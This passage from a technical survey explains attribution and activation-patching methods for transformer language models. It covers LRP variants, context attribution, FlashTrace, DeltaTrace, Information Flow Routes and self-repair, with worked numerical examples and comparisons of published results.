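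relevance passed from neuron j to input i = (contribution of i to j / total of all contributions to j) × relevance of j

If a neuron with relevance 8 received contributions of 3 and 1, the inputs get 6 and 2. If it received 3 and −1, they get 12 and −4. Shares can become very large when contributions nearly cancel, so in practice the rule adds a small constant to the size of the total.

Relevance is harder to divide in attention because attention multiplies the attention weights by the value vectors, and both depend on the input. CP-LRP, the method in *XAI for Transformers* (2022), treats the weights as constants and sends all the relevance through the values. On two small transformers, one for film reviews and one for handwritten digits, CP-LRP's scores added up to nearly the output score, while gradient-times-input scores often did not.

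CP-LRP therefore gives a word such as "without" no credit for redirecting later heads. Achtibat and colleagues criticised this omission when they introduced AttnLRP in 2024. AttnLRP gives half of the relevance to the values and half to the attention weights, then passes the weights' half back through the softmax to the queries and keys. The softmax rule is

relevance of score i = z_i × (R_i − a_i × sum of all R)

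where z_i is the attention score before the softmax, a_i is the resulting weight, and R_i is the relevance that weight received. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) derives the same rule by applying gradient times input to the softmax.

The rule therefore has the same problem with flat functions. Suppose a head puts nearly all its weight on one token. That token's a_i is about 1 and its R_i is about equal to the sum, so the bracket is about zero. The queries and keys get almost no credit, although they are the reason the head picked that token. Some relevance also disappears at this step. In tests on image models, *HiLRP* (2026) found that only 0.29 of the relevance remained under AttnLRP's softmax rule, compared with 0.82 when the weights were treated as constants. AttnLRP was still better at locating the relevant part of the picture in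 one standard model, so a method that conserves more relevance does not necessarily find the right input more accurately.

### CP-LRP and AttnLRP compared with leave-one-out

*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, BlackboxNLP 2025) compares the two versions, starting with a flaw in AttnLRP's equal split. If a network computes 2 × 3 × 4 = 24 by multiplying 2 by 3 first, the three numbers get relevance of 6, 6 and 12, but if it multiplies 3 by 4 first, they get 12, 6 and 6. The relevance changes with the order of multiplication even though the function is the same. For either order, leave-one-out gives each number 24, and integrated gradients from zero gives each 8.

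They confirmed this with two attention networks that had no softmax and classified small images of digits. The networks shared their weights and computed the same function, but AttnLRP's scores for the two had a correlation of only 0.79. Ordinary attention has a softmax between the two multiplications, which prevents regrouping them, so this part of the evidence applies to ordinary transformers only indirectly.

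The main experiment used versions of BERT-base, a 12-layer model, trained to classify film reviews as positive or negative. The SST dataset contains single sentences, and the IMDB dataset contains full reviews. You et al. masked each token in turn, measured the change in the logit of the predicted class, and correlated these changes with each method's scores. The table shows the average correlations.

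| Method | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.26 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| Attention rollout | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.00 |

On short texts, the cruder version of LRP agreed with leave-one-out much better than AttnLRP did. You et al. then treated the attention weights as constants in some layers and used AttnLRP's rules in the rest. On SST, treating the weights as constants in the last six layers gave a correlation of 0.55 with leave-one-out, slightly better than in all twelve. Treating them as constants only in the first six gave 0.29. You et al. conclude that AttnLRP's softmax rule causes the most error in middle and late layers. They suggest this is because attention is often spread more evenly there, so the slope of the softmax poorly predicts the effect of removing a token.

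The IMDB results support only part of this conclusion. Constant weights in the first seven to nine layers raised the correlation from 0.25 to 0.30, but constant weights in the last two layers alone lowered it to 0.20. The middle layers mattered on both datasets, but the benefit of constant weights in the last layers did not extend to the longer IMDB texts.

Leave-one-out is also an imperfect standard. A long review may express the same opinion in a dozen places, so removing one word changes little and the scores are mostly noise. This could explain why every correlation on IMDB is low. You et al. also removed tokens cumulatively, in order of score, to check how well each ranking separated relevant from irrelevant tokens. On SST, leave-one-out's ranking did slightly worse (0.78) than AttnLRP's (0.83) and CP-LRP's (0.79). The correlations with leave-one-out therefore favour CP-LRP as a substitute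 that takes less compute, but they don't settle which method is more accurate.

The most surprising result is that integrated gradients' scores on BERT were unrelated to the effects of removing words, even though the method satisfies completeness and does not depend on the order of multiplications. The baseline and the scaling may both be partly responsible. You et al. divided each set of scores by its total, which reverses all the signs when the total is negative. The experiment also covers only one older model that classifies whole texts, so the ranking could differ in models that generate text.

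### A contribution matrix for each layer

The scores described so far don't show in which layer one token influenced another. *LIG* (Suzuki, Hino and Murata, 2026) applies integrated gradients to one layer at a time, attributing a single token's vector as it leaves the layer to the token vectors that entered it.

Integrated gradients needs a target that is a single number, and a vector is many. LIG (Layer-wise Integrated Gradients) therefore uses a distance:

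target for token j = length of (output vector of j − output vector of j at the baseline)

Completeness means that the contributions of all the input tokens add up to this distance, so dividing each contribution by the distance gives shares that sum to one. Repeating this for every token j gives a table with one row for each token entering the layer and one column for each token leaving it. BERT-base has 12 of these tables, one per layer. They look like attention heatmaps, but they also reflect the value vectors and the MLP.

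In one sentence about a firm's falling profit, each token's contributions in the first layer came mainly from itself and its neighbours. By about the fourth layer, the words for the drop in profit received contributions from "a decline of 19%", much later in the sentence. In the last few layers, contributions were spread fairly evenly over the whole sentence. Suzuki and colleagues present this as a qualitative example and did not measure how common the pattern is.

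Their main test was about consistency. One can calculate the shares for a whole layer at once, or calculate them separately for the attention heads and for the rest of the layer and then combine them:

combined share of i in j = sum over heads of (share of i in the head's output at j) × (share of that head in j's new vector)

Suzuki and colleagues compared the two results on 1,700 newspaper sentences. The baseline for attention mattered most. The best choice gave every token the vector of token j, so that the calculation measured what the other tokens added to j. When the whole-layer calculation used the same baseline, the average distance between the two sets of shares was 0.214. When it used a zero baseline, the smallest average distance from any combination was 0.769. Changing the baseline for the rest of the layer barely altered the results.

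Suzuki and colleagues warn against comparing distances across different whole-layer baselines. The two calculations also cover slightly different sources. The separate version never varies what token j already has in the residual stream. The whole-layer version varies it when the baseline is zero, and may then give token j a large share for keeping its own vector. When the baseline is token j's own vector, neither version varies it, which probably accounts for some of the better agreement. But with that baseline, token j's share in itself is zero by construction and has to be estimated separately.

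Two versions of integrated gradients can agree without either predicting the effect of an intervention, and the comparison with leave-one-out on BERT gives some reason to doubt that either does. The distance also discards direction, as vector length did for attention. LIG is therefore better suited to describing where a layer mixes information than to explaining a particular output word. It also takes a lot of computation, and Suzuki and colleagues have so far tried it only on BERT-base.

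### Why one word and not another

The attribution for a particular output word often depends as much on the score being explained as on the method. *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (2022) reports that gradient times input on a single word's score usually ranks the token immediately before the prediction highest. That token often matters for grammatical reasons that apply to thousands of possible words. For example, almost any singular noun becomes more likely after "lies a".

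Contrastive attribution avoids this by using the difference between two words' logits as the target. It needs no new attribution method. Leave-one-out, Shapley values, gradient times input, integrated gradients and both versions of LRP are all linear in the target, so a token's contrastive score is its score for the first word minus its score for the second.

Here are some invented scores for the kitchen prompt:

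| Token | Score for "knife" | Score for "spoon" | "knife" minus "spoon" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final "a" | 4.0 | 4.0 | 0 |
| "chopping" | 2.0 | 0.5 | +1.5 |
| "without" | −1.0 | 0.5 | −1.5 |

The article gets the most credit for "knife" alone, but none for "knife" over "spoon". Of the two words that still get credit in that contrast, one favours "knife" and the other favours "spoon".

In *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability*, Jacovi, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) projected a text classifier's hidden representation onto the part that distinguishes two labels, then measured the influence of the input. With several possible labels, this can show that a phrase supports a label against one alternative but not against another.

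The choice of the second word can also hide an important influence. An instruction not to mention knives might lower the logits of "knife" and "cleaver" by the same amount. The instruction would then get no credit for the difference between them, even if it was the reason neither word appeared.

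## Which document or earlier step did a long answer draw on?

A long answer is harder to attribute than a single word because most of its words depend partly on words the model wrote earlier. Suppose a prompt contains the sentence "The kitchen was refitted in 2019", and a user asks when the five-year guarantee runs out. The model writes "The work dates from 2019, and five years later is 2024." It can predict "2024" from its own sentence alone. An attribution for "2024" will therefore give most of the credit to the "2019" in the answer and little to the "2019" in the prompt, even though the year originally came from the prompt.

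In *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured this effect on synthetic retrieval tasks, using AttnLRP to explain answers from Qwen3 8B. The model's own reasoning received about 80% of the attribution, rising to over 90% as the reasoning grew longer. The recovery rate, which is the share of the relevant prompt tokens that a method ranks in its top 10%, fell from 26% to below 10%.

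The credit for the written step is not a mistake, since the step did contribute directly to the final word. But someone who asks where an answer came from usually wants to know what led to the step. One solution is to make the whole response the target, reasoning included:

log-probability of response = sum over t of log p(token t | prompt, response tokens before t)

Researchers keep the response fixed, change the prompt, and score how likely each word of the response is under the new prompt. If removing the sentence about the kitchen makes the first "2019" in the response unlikely, the total score falls, so the sentence gets credit for its effect on that step. But because the total covers every word of the response, a source that influenced only the phrasing gets credit alongside one that determined the conclusion.

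### Removing random sets of sentences

*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang et al., 2024) applies this idea to the sentences or passages in a prompt. It removes random subsets of them, records the log-probability of the original response each time, and fits a linear model to the results:

log-probability ≈ b + sum over i of w_i × (1 if sentence i is present, 0 if not)

The weight w_i is the sentence's score. The fit is sparse because it penalises large weights and pushes small ones to zero. This helps with long contexts, where sentences may far outnumber runs but only a few sentences matter.

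In an invented example, the context has three sentences about a café. A is "The café shuts at nine", B is "Its doors close at 9 p.m.", and C is "On Sundays it shuts at six". The response is "It closes at nine."

| Sentences present | Log-probability of the response |
|---|---|
| None | −5 |
| C only | −6 |
| A, B or both, without C | −1 |
| A, B or both, with C | −2 |

Leave-one-out starts from the full context, where the log-probability is −2. Removing only A or only B changes nothing because the other is still there. Removing only C raises the log-probability to −1. The scores for A, B and C are therefore 0, 0 and −1, so only C, which makes the answer less likely, appears to have any influence.

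Fitting the linear model to all eight subsets without a penalty gives A and B weights of 2 and C a weight of −1. A's weight is the average of its effect when B is absent (4) and when B is present (0). The three weights are also the Shapley values in this example. A penalty that moves every weight 1 closer to zero leaves 1, 1 and 0, so a sparse fit can also hide weak evidence against the answer.

The linear model cannot represent the redundancy. Without the penalty, it correctly predicts that removing both A and B lowers the log-probability by 4, but it wrongly predicts that removing A alone lowers it by 2. A high weight on a sentence therefore doesn't mean that deleting it would change the answer.

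According to *TracLLM*, Shapley-style methods perform poorly on long contexts, require too much computation, or both. Its intended uses include investigating prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in text that the model reads.

### Passing credit back through the model's own words

FlashTrace, the method that Pan and colleagues propose, starts from the final answer and works backwards in hops. The first hop divides the credit for the answer between the prompt and the reasoning. The next hop explains the reasoning tokens, weighting each by the credit it has just received. A prompt token's final score is

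first-hop credit + ρ₁ × second-hop credit + ρ₁ × ρ₂ × third-hop credit + …

where ρ₁ and ρ₂ are the shares of credit that went to the reasoning in the first and second hops. Suppose the first hop gives the kitchen sentence 0.02, the user's question 0.08 and the reasoning 0.90. The second hop gives them 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4. The kitchen sentence then scores 0.02 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.47, and the question scores 0.08 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.17. The remaining 0.36 is still in the reasoning and would need a further hop.

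Within each hop, FlashTrace measures how much a contribution z adds to the size of a vector y:

score = max(0, |y| − |y − z|)

Here |y| is the sum of the absolute values of the numbers in y. In the invented knife-and-spoon model, where the final state was (3, 4), the attention head's (2, 0) scores 2 and the MLP's (0, 3) scores 3. The formula does not use the unembedding vectors, so it cannot explain why the model preferred "spoon" to "knife". It also never gives a negative score. Pan and colleagues state that the scores measure how much of a token's representation reaches the target, not a direct causal effect.

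FlashTrace's main advantage is speed. An attention head copies the same transformed vector from a source token to every later position that reads it, so FlashTrace can add up the attention weights over a whole span of text before doing the slow vector calculation. For a target of 5,000 tokens, FlashTrace took under 20 seconds, compared with over 38 minutes for IFR (Information Flow Routes), the fastest older method in the test.

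Pan and colleagues also tested accuracy by deleting the highest-ranked prompt tokens in steps and measuring how quickly the response's probability fell. The score is the area under the probability curve, so lower is better. FlashTrace scored 0.128 on MoreHopQA, a set of questions that need several facts, while IFR scored 0.146. On mathematics problems the gap was small (0.348 against 0.354). Tracing every reasoning token separately scored slightly better on MoreHopQA (0.116) but took 11.2 seconds instead of 0.72.

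FlashTrace's largest lead was in recovering relevant tokens on variable tracking, where the model follows a value through a chain of assignments. In *DeltaTrace*, Liang, Wu and colleagues (2026) repeated this test on the same released examples and got very different results. The table gives both papers' recovery rates for two versions of the task, each with a budget of 10% of the tokens.

| Method | Two-step chains, Pan | Two-step chains, Liang | Four-step chains, Pan | Four-step chains, Liang |
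|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFR | 13.6% | 81.2% | 25.3% | 70.1% |
| AttnLRP | 21.2% | 83.4% | 22.9% | 70.5% |
| FlashTrace | 69.8% | 72.4% | 75.5% | 68.3% |
| DeltaTrace | – | 93.8% | – | 71.3% |

Liang and colleagues explained only the answer tokens, counted only tokens in the body of the passage, and ran FlashTrace with three recursive hops instead of one. Choices like these seem to matter at least as much as the choice between FlashTrace and the older methods.

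DeltaTrace usually keeps the reasoning in the target. It runs the model on the full prompt and again with all the source tokens masked, then divides the difference in the target's log-probability among the source tokens. At each operation, it uses the slope between the two runs instead of a gradient. For a function of a single input, this gives the same score as integrated gradients with the same baseline. The scores can be negative and always add up to the whole difference.

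DeltaTrace had the best deletion scores on 10 of 13 tasks, including 0.232 on the mathematics problems, where FlashTrace scored 0.349 (lower is better). FlashTrace did better on the three tasks that asked for several keys at once. The deletion test masks tokens with the end-of-sequence token, which DeltaTrace also uses as its baseline, so the test may favour DeltaTrace somewhat.

Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Evidence*, extend the approach to models that read images as well as text. They object that FlashTrace follows only a few hops, while evidence from an image may reach the answer through many reasoning words. Their method, VTRACE, puts the direct contribution of each token to each later token into a matrix W and adds up all the routes:

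R = γW + γ²W² + γ³W³ + … = (I − γW)⁻¹ − I

The parameter γ controls how much weight longer routes get. The series ends after finitely many terms because tokens contribute only to later tokens. Suppose γ is 1, an image patch contributes 0.2 to each of ten reasoning words, and each of those words contributes 0.2 to the answer. Each route then carries 0.04, and together they carry 0.4. In one example, the relevant evidence was an officer's cap in a picture of 176 patches. The cap ranked 164th by direct attribution, 51st by its strongest route, and 2nd when VTRACE added up all the routes.

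This seems to conflict with the results for RIFT, where the single best route predicted influence better than a sum. However, rollout and flow add up raw attention, while VTRACE's matrix also accounts for what each token's vector adds to the receiving position. The studies also used different tests, and Yuan and colleagues' main ablation compares all routes with direct attribution, not with the best route. Without the indirect routes, the deletion score for images and text together worsened from 0.187 to 0.273.

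VTRACE also has to put image patches and words on one scale. It masks the image, the text and then both, and splits the total effect with a two-player Shapley value. If these lower the log-probability by 3, 5 and 10, the image's share is

½ × (3 + 10 − 5) = 4

and the text's share is 6. VTRACE then rescales the patch scores so that their total matches this ratio. On six benchmarks with Qwen3-VL-8B, it outperformed all seven other methods. When it ranked images and text together, its average deletion score was 18.0% lower than the best alternative's. It also did better when the model's answer was wrong (0.176 against 0.200), so the attributions do not depend on the model having used the right evidence.

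*Segment-Level Attribution for Selective Learning of Long Reasoning Traces* uses integrated gradients and reports that only a small fraction of a long reasoning trace contributes meaningfully to the answer. In *Reasoning Fails Where Step Flow Breaks*, Xu, Pan and colleagues describe a related failure in which a model's early layers concentrate on the current step and barely use earlier steps.

### When the right document is in the prompt but the answer is wrong

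In retrieval-augmented generation, software searches for relevant passages and adds them to the prompt. Models can still give wrong answers even when the passages contain the right one. Guo, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails*, compared graphs of the internal features behind 500 correct and 500 wrong answers from Llama 3 8B on each of three datasets. They merged the features at each token position, so the graphs showed how tokens influenced one another.

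The graphs for correct answers had longer paths and more connections than those for wrong answers, where influence was concentrated in a few tokens. Guo and colleagues then examined 667 questions whose prompts mixed useful and distracting passages. For wrong answers, the question tokens had less influence on one another and more on answer words that matched the retrieved text. Guo and colleagues conclude that the model was matching surface wording before it had properly processed the question.

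The correlation alone doesn't establish this, because correct answers may come from easier questions. The paper also reports an intervention that, in the lower layers, multiplied attention among question tokens by 1.5 and halved attention to the retrieved text. In the higher layers, it strengthened the connection between the question and the generated text. Accuracy rose from 56.5% to 61.6%, which is about 34 more correct answers. This supports the idea that attention to the question matters, but the experiment made all three changes together, so it doesn't show which ones helped.

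A classifier trained on the graphs also detected wrong answers better than the model did when asked to judge itself, by 11.53% on average. Guo and colleagues call these answers "unfaithful", but their labels record only whether an answer was correct. A model can answer correctly from memory, or use a document and still answer wrongly.

### Treating a whole turn as one source

Graphs of internal features become unmanageable in long conversations because each token adds its own features. Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, average the hidden states over a whole turn (one message from the user or the assistant) before extracting features:

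average state of a turn = (sum of the hidden states of its tokens) / (number of tokens)

They train a sparse autoencoder, a network that rebuilds each vector from a small number of learned features, on these averages. With up to 128 features per turn, the graph for a conversation of ten turns and 250 tokens needs about 5,000 nodes across four layers, compared with about 128,000 if it had features for every token.

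They tested the graphs on an invented 12-paragraph system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of a conversation). Each of eight user messages was relevant to one paragraph, and that paragraph's share of the attribution always rose compared with a neutral message, but only by 0.3 to 1.8 percentage points. For a message about feeling hopeless, the paragraph about a crisis line rose from 6.2% to 7.2%. The paragraph giving the assistant's name had 20.2% even with the neutral message, so raw shares are a poor guide to which instruction mattered. Features for individual tokens gave almost the same results, which suggests that averaging made the graph smaller with little effect on this test's results.

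Averaging features over a turn loses detail, so a word that appears once in a long document may barely affect the average. When a language model had to match a list of features to the right turn out of ten, it succeeded 73.9% of the time with turn-averaged features and 95.0% with the strongest features from individual tokens. Predicted effects between features also matched intervention results less closely when the features were averaged over turns than when they came from individual tokens.

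### Cited sources and used sources

A citation supports a sentence if the cited document says what the sentence claims, which a reader can check by comparing the two. Testing whether the model used the document is a separate task that requires an intervention.

In the café example, B supports "It closes at nine", but removing B leaves the response just as likely. The model may still have copied from B, since it could rely on A once B was gone. If removing both A and B makes the response less likely, the response depended on at least one of them. If the response stays likely, the closing time probably came from the model's training, and citing B would be accurate but wouldn't explain how the model got its answer.

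Neither Pan and colleagues nor Liang and colleagues compared a model's written citations with the sources it used, so their tests don't show how often the two differ. But Liang and colleagues' results on HotpotQA, whose questions come with a list of supporting facts, show that a method can find the facts that support an answer without accurately identifying the text the model used. Of the seven methods, AttnLRP recovered all the supporting facts for the most questions (87.5%), but it also had the worst deletion score, 0.155 compared with 0.028 for DeltaTrace (lower is better).

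Part of this gap may come from the tests, since one ranked sentences and the other tokens, and there were only 48 questions. The recovery rate also assumes that the model used the evidence it should have. If a model ignored the supporting passage and answered from memory, an attribution that correctly gave the passage no credit would lower the score.

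## Which layers and attention heads carried the information?

Once researchers know that an answer depended on a sentence in the prompt, they can look for the layers and attention heads that carried the information from that sentence to the answer. The most direct method is activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a model into another and measures what changes. This takes many runs, so researchers also use faster estimates, and some methods avoid interventions. All of these methods can underrate an important component, because other parts of the network often compensate when a researcher removes it.

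### Patching a pair of prompts

A model completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome" and "The Louvre is in" with "Paris". Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, use this pair because the prompts differ only in the landmark. The basic experiment has four steps:

1. In the clean run, the model processes the Colosseum prompt and the researcher saves its activations.
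2. In the corrupted run, the model processes the Louvre prompt and the researcher records the logits of "Rome" and "Paris".
3. In the patched run, the model processes the Louvre prompt again, but the researcher overwrites one activation with the saved one from the clean run.
4. The researcher measures how far the output has moved from "Paris" towards "Rome".

Suppose the logit of "Rome" minus the logit of "Paris" is 4 in the clean run, −3 in the corrupted run and 0.5 in the patched run. The patch then restores half of the difference:

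share restored = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted) = (0.5 + 3) / (4 + 3) = 0.5

Repeating this for the residual stream at every layer and position gives a map of where the information was. We know the results at both ends of the map in advance. Before the first layer, the runs differ only at the landmark, so restoring that position restores everything. After the last layer, the model computes the next word from the final position alone, so restoring any other position has no effect. The middle of the map is the useful part because it shows the layers where the information moves from the landmark to the final position.

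The second prompt determines what the experiment can find. Replacing the English prompt with "Il Colosseo è dentro" traces the language, while changing "in the city of" to "in the country of" traces which fact about the Colosseum the model retrieves. A component that behaves the same on both prompts will not show up, even if the answer depends on it.

Heimersheim and Nanda prefer to measure the difference between two logits, because a component that adds 2 to a logit may raise the word's probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the word's initial probability. But the difference can also mislead, because the corrupted model strongly favours "Paris", and a patch that merely damages the model may lower "Paris" and appear to restore "Rome". They recommend checking the two logits separately.

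### Restoring and removing

Copying a clean activation into the corrupted run tests whether it is sufficient to restore the answer. Copying a corrupted activation into the clean run tests whether the original was necessary to keep the answer. Researchers call the first denoising and the second noising. The results can differ completely when two components, A and B, work together:

| How A and B produce the answer | Restore A alone | Remove A alone |
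|---|---|---|
| Both are needed | No change | Answer lost |
| Either is enough | Answer restored | No change |

Removing components one at a time therefore misses backups, while restoring them one at a time misses components that depend on each other. *PatchLens* (2026), a guide to these techniques for non-experts, gives the usual interpretation that if restoring an activation leaves the output unchanged, the relevant information was elsewhere. The first row of the table is an exception, because A may carry half of the necessary information and have no effect until B carries the other half.

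It is also easy to read too much into a positive result. Heimersheim and Nanda give a made-up example of a small circuit (a set of components that perform a task) that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer combines the two words. If both words are replaced with random ones, restoring the neuron's output brings back "Prize", but restoring the head's output does not. Removal shows that the head, the neuron and both word embeddings are necessary. The neuron looked sufficient only because its saved output already contained the results of the earlier steps.

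### Causal tracing and where facts are stored

The best-known early use of patching was causal tracing, which Meng, Bau and colleagues introduced in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). They added random noise to the prompt's embeddings instead of using a second prompt, then restored individual activations to see which brought back the correct fact. The results pointed to MLPs in the middle layers, at the position of the subject. They then edited the weights of those MLPs to change facts the model recalled.

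Hase, Bansal and colleagues reported in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) that the layers identified by causal tracing did not predict which layers were best to edit. A successful edit therefore doesn't show that causal tracing found where the model stores the fact.

The Nobel example suggests why a trace can correctly identify the route information took without showing where to edit the model. Restoring an activation shows that it carries enough information to recover the answer on this prompt, but earlier layers may have supplied that information. An edit only has to write a new answer strongly enough somewhere for later layers to pick it up.

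Heimersheim and Nanda cite a later finding that if the random noise is only slightly weaker than in the original experiments, the model can recover the right answer without any patch. They recommend using pairs of prompts instead, and drawing conclusions only about the difference between those prompts. On this reading, causal tracing is evidence about what passed through a layer on certain inputs, and much weaker evidence about where the weights store a fact.

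### Following one path at a time

Patching a component changes the input to everything that later reads from it, so patching alone can't distinguish a direct effect from an indirect one. A head might raise the logit of "knife" directly or through a later MLP. Path patching separates these cases by sending the patched activation to only one chosen receiver, while every other component gets the original. If the head works entirely through the MLP, changing only what the output layer receives from the head won't change the logit.

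Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Skill Path*, argue that this still tests one component or connection at a time and can miss dependencies along a longer chain. They want to remove whole paths, but an MLP mixes its inputs non-linearly, so its output doesn't split neatly into one part for each path. They therefore add a term for the remainder:

MLP(attention output + stream) = MLP(attention output) + MLP(stream) + remainder

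They used this decomposition to identify between 325 and 622 paths in GPT-2 Small for each of several skills, such as continuing a repeated sequence. Removing these paths changed the output in almost every sample, while removing 500 random paths had much less effect.

This is good evidence that the paths matter as a group. It doesn't show how much each one contributes, because Chen and colleagues select paths by how often they appear in pruned circuits rather than by the size of their effect. The split also evaluates each MLP on pieces of its input that it never processes separately in a real run, and the remainder doesn't belong to any single path.

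### Estimating patches with gradients

GPT-2 Small has 144 attention heads. Patching each of them at every position of a 15-token prompt takes 2,160 runs, and testing every connection between components takes far more. Attribution patching estimates all the effects from one clean run, one corrupted run and one backward pass:

estimated effect = sum over i of (z*_i − z_i) × ∂M/∂z_i

M is the quantity to explain, such as a logit difference, z is the original activation in the run the researcher would change, and z* is its replacement from the other run. For a connection between two components, the method uses the difference in the sender's output and the gradient at the receiver's input. This is gradient times input with a second run as the baseline, applied to internal activations instead of words.

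The estimate assumes that M keeps changing at its initial rate from z to z*. That works for small changes, but swapping an activation can be a large change. Suppose a head gives one position a weight of 0.99, and a patch would lower that position's score before the softmax by 10. The slope of the softmax there is 0.99 × 0.01, so the estimated drop in weight is about 0.10, to 0.89. The weight would actually fall to 0.004. The head would almost entirely stop reading that position, but attribution patching would give only a modest estimate of the effect.

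A method that estimates the effect of each patch less accurately can still find a better circuit. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) reports that edge attribution patching, which estimates the effects of patching connections, outperformed an automated search that used real patches and removed connections greedily.

### The same head at different positions

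Automated searches often add up a connection's scores over all token positions. If a connection scores 100 at one position and −100 at another, the total is zero and the search discards it. A connection with small effects at many positions may also outrank one with a large effect at a single position.

Haklay and colleagues measured both problems on a standard task in which GPT-2 Small must complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Allowing scores to cancel across positions replaced 17.1% of the top 1% of connections. Adding up many small effects, instead of taking the largest at any position, replaced 17.5%. By comparison, rankings from different subsets of the data differed by 3.9%.

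Their method, position-aware edge attribution patching (PEAP), scores each connection separately at every position. To score a connection between two positions, it replaces one key, value or query, recomputes the head's output exactly, and uses a gradient only for the rest of the network. The exact recomputation avoids the softmax error described above for the tested head, but not for later heads.

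Prompts of different lengths create another difficulty, because the tenth token may be a name in one prompt and a verb in another. Haklay and colleagues solve this with a schema, which groups tokens by their role. For example, "War" and "Black Plague" can both be the subject in a sentence about how long something lasted. A language model can write the schema and apply it to each prompt. When they also told the language model which tokens had large gradients, the resulting circuits matched the predictions of the model being studied about as well as circuits from human-written schemas did.

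Across three tasks, on GPT-2 Small and Llama 3 8B, position-aware circuits needed far fewer connections to reproduce the model's answers than circuits that ignore position. In one task the reduction was several orders of magnitude. Some of that gain comes from how size is defined, since a circuit that ignores position has to include a connection at every position even if it uses it at only one. This is also a good reason to keep track of position when tracing a particular answer. The method still requires every prompt to have its roles in the same order, which many ordinary texts don't.

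### Information Flow Routes

Ferrando and Voita (2024), in *Information Flow Routes*, avoid patching entirely. They run the model once and treat each hidden state as a sum of the vectors that feed into it. They score each vector's closeness to that sum with the same formula as FlashTrace, max(0, |y| − |y − z|), and divide by the total:

importance of z = closeness of z / total closeness of all the vectors that add up to y

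The calculation treats attention weights as constants and gives each head a separate vector for every position it reads. Starting from the final hidden state, it keeps the connections whose importance exceeds a threshold, moves to the hidden states they come from, and repeats. Ferrando and Voita used thresholds between 0.01 and 0.04.

In the invented kitchen model, the stream starts at (1, 1) and the head adds (1.5, 0.5) from "chopping" and (0.5, −0.5) from the prompt's "knife", which makes (3, 1). The importance scores are:

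| Vector | Closeness to (3, 1) | Importance | Contribution to "knife" minus "spoon" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing stream, (1, 1) | 2 | 50% | 0 |
| From "chopping", (1.5, 0.5) | 2 | 50% | +1 |
| From the prompt's "knife", (0.5, −0.5) | 0 | 0% | +1 |

The method would discard the connection from "knife", although that connection contributes as much to the logit difference as the one from "chopping", because the routes, like attention rollout, don't target a particular logit. A vector that mainly cancels part of the stream also scores zero, so a suppressing head can disappear from the graph.

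The main advantage of Information Flow Routes is speed. On a batch of 50 prompts from the Mary-and-John task, it took 5 seconds, against a published figure of 8 minutes for ACDC, an automated patching search. It also works on any text, without a second prompt. Earlier patching experiments had already identified most of the heads in the routes. Several of the others were active on almost every prompt. Most of these general-purpose heads dropped out when Ferrando and Voita compared the routes with those for prompts containing three different names, which suggests that patching had missed them because they were active on both of its prompts.

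They also argue that patching depends too heavily on the researcher's choice of second prompt. In one task, the model completes "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17" with a number above 41. Earlier researchers had used a second prompt with "01" as the starting year. The routes for both prompts relied on much the same heads, presumably because finding a number above 01 still requires a comparison. With "00" instead, the task-specific heads became less important.

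I see this more as a warning about badly chosen comparisons than as a reason to give up patching, because the choice of comparison also lets a researcher isolate one fact.

*The Same But Different* (2024), a study of multilingual models, used both methods. They gave consistent results on the paper's main claims, but the paper found that Information Flow Routes tend to produce larger and more generic circuits.

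### Self-repair

Interventions can miss heads that matter. If removing a head barely changes the answer, the head may have been irrelevant, or another part of the model may have taken over its work. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied this compensation in *The Hydra Effect*, using a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family and prompts that asked for facts, such as which sport Honus Wagner played.

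They measured each layer's importance by its direct contribution to the logit of the model's top answer (its direct logit attribution) and by how much that logit changed when they replaced the layer's output with its output on other prompts. For most prompts and layers, the change from replacement was smaller than the direct contribution. It should have been larger, because replacement removes the direct contribution and may also disrupt later layers.

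When McGrath and colleagues replaced the output of attention layer 18 in one example, later layers compensated. Attention layer 20 contributed much more to the answer than before, and some late MLPs, which normally lowered the answer's logit, lowered it less. The model was trained without dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network, so the compensation can't simply be a response to losing components during training.

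In the Mary-and-John task, backup heads start copying the name when a researcher disables the heads that normally do it. Such repair is usually incomplete. Heimersheim and Nanda, citing the Hydra study, say it restores about 70% of the lost effect, so removing a component that adds 10 to a logit might lower it by only 3. A drop of that size is often still visible, but the drop from removing a smaller contribution could easily be too small to distinguish from noise.

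Some of the repair happens without a backup component. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) identifies normalisation as one cause. Removing one component can make the remaining ones count for more, as in the invented kitchen model. Copy suppression can have a similar effect, because a head that lowers the logit of a predicted word suppresses it less once the prediction weakens.

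Layers may offset each other even when nobody intervenes. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) measures the cosine similarity between the vectors that different layers add to the residual stream. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors in the same direction, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposites. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, neighbouring layers averaged about −0.2, so each layer tended to reverse part of what the previous one had written. Layers further apart did not show this pattern. The paper also reports interventions in which a layer adjusted its correction to the strength of the previous layer's output.

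Weakening one layer should therefore also weaken the next layer's correction, which would make the first layer seem less important than its direct contribution suggests. GPT-2 does not show this pattern, and much of the evidence on circuits comes from GPT-2 Small, so that evidence may understate how often neighbouring layers cancel each other in newer models.

### Repair inside the softmax

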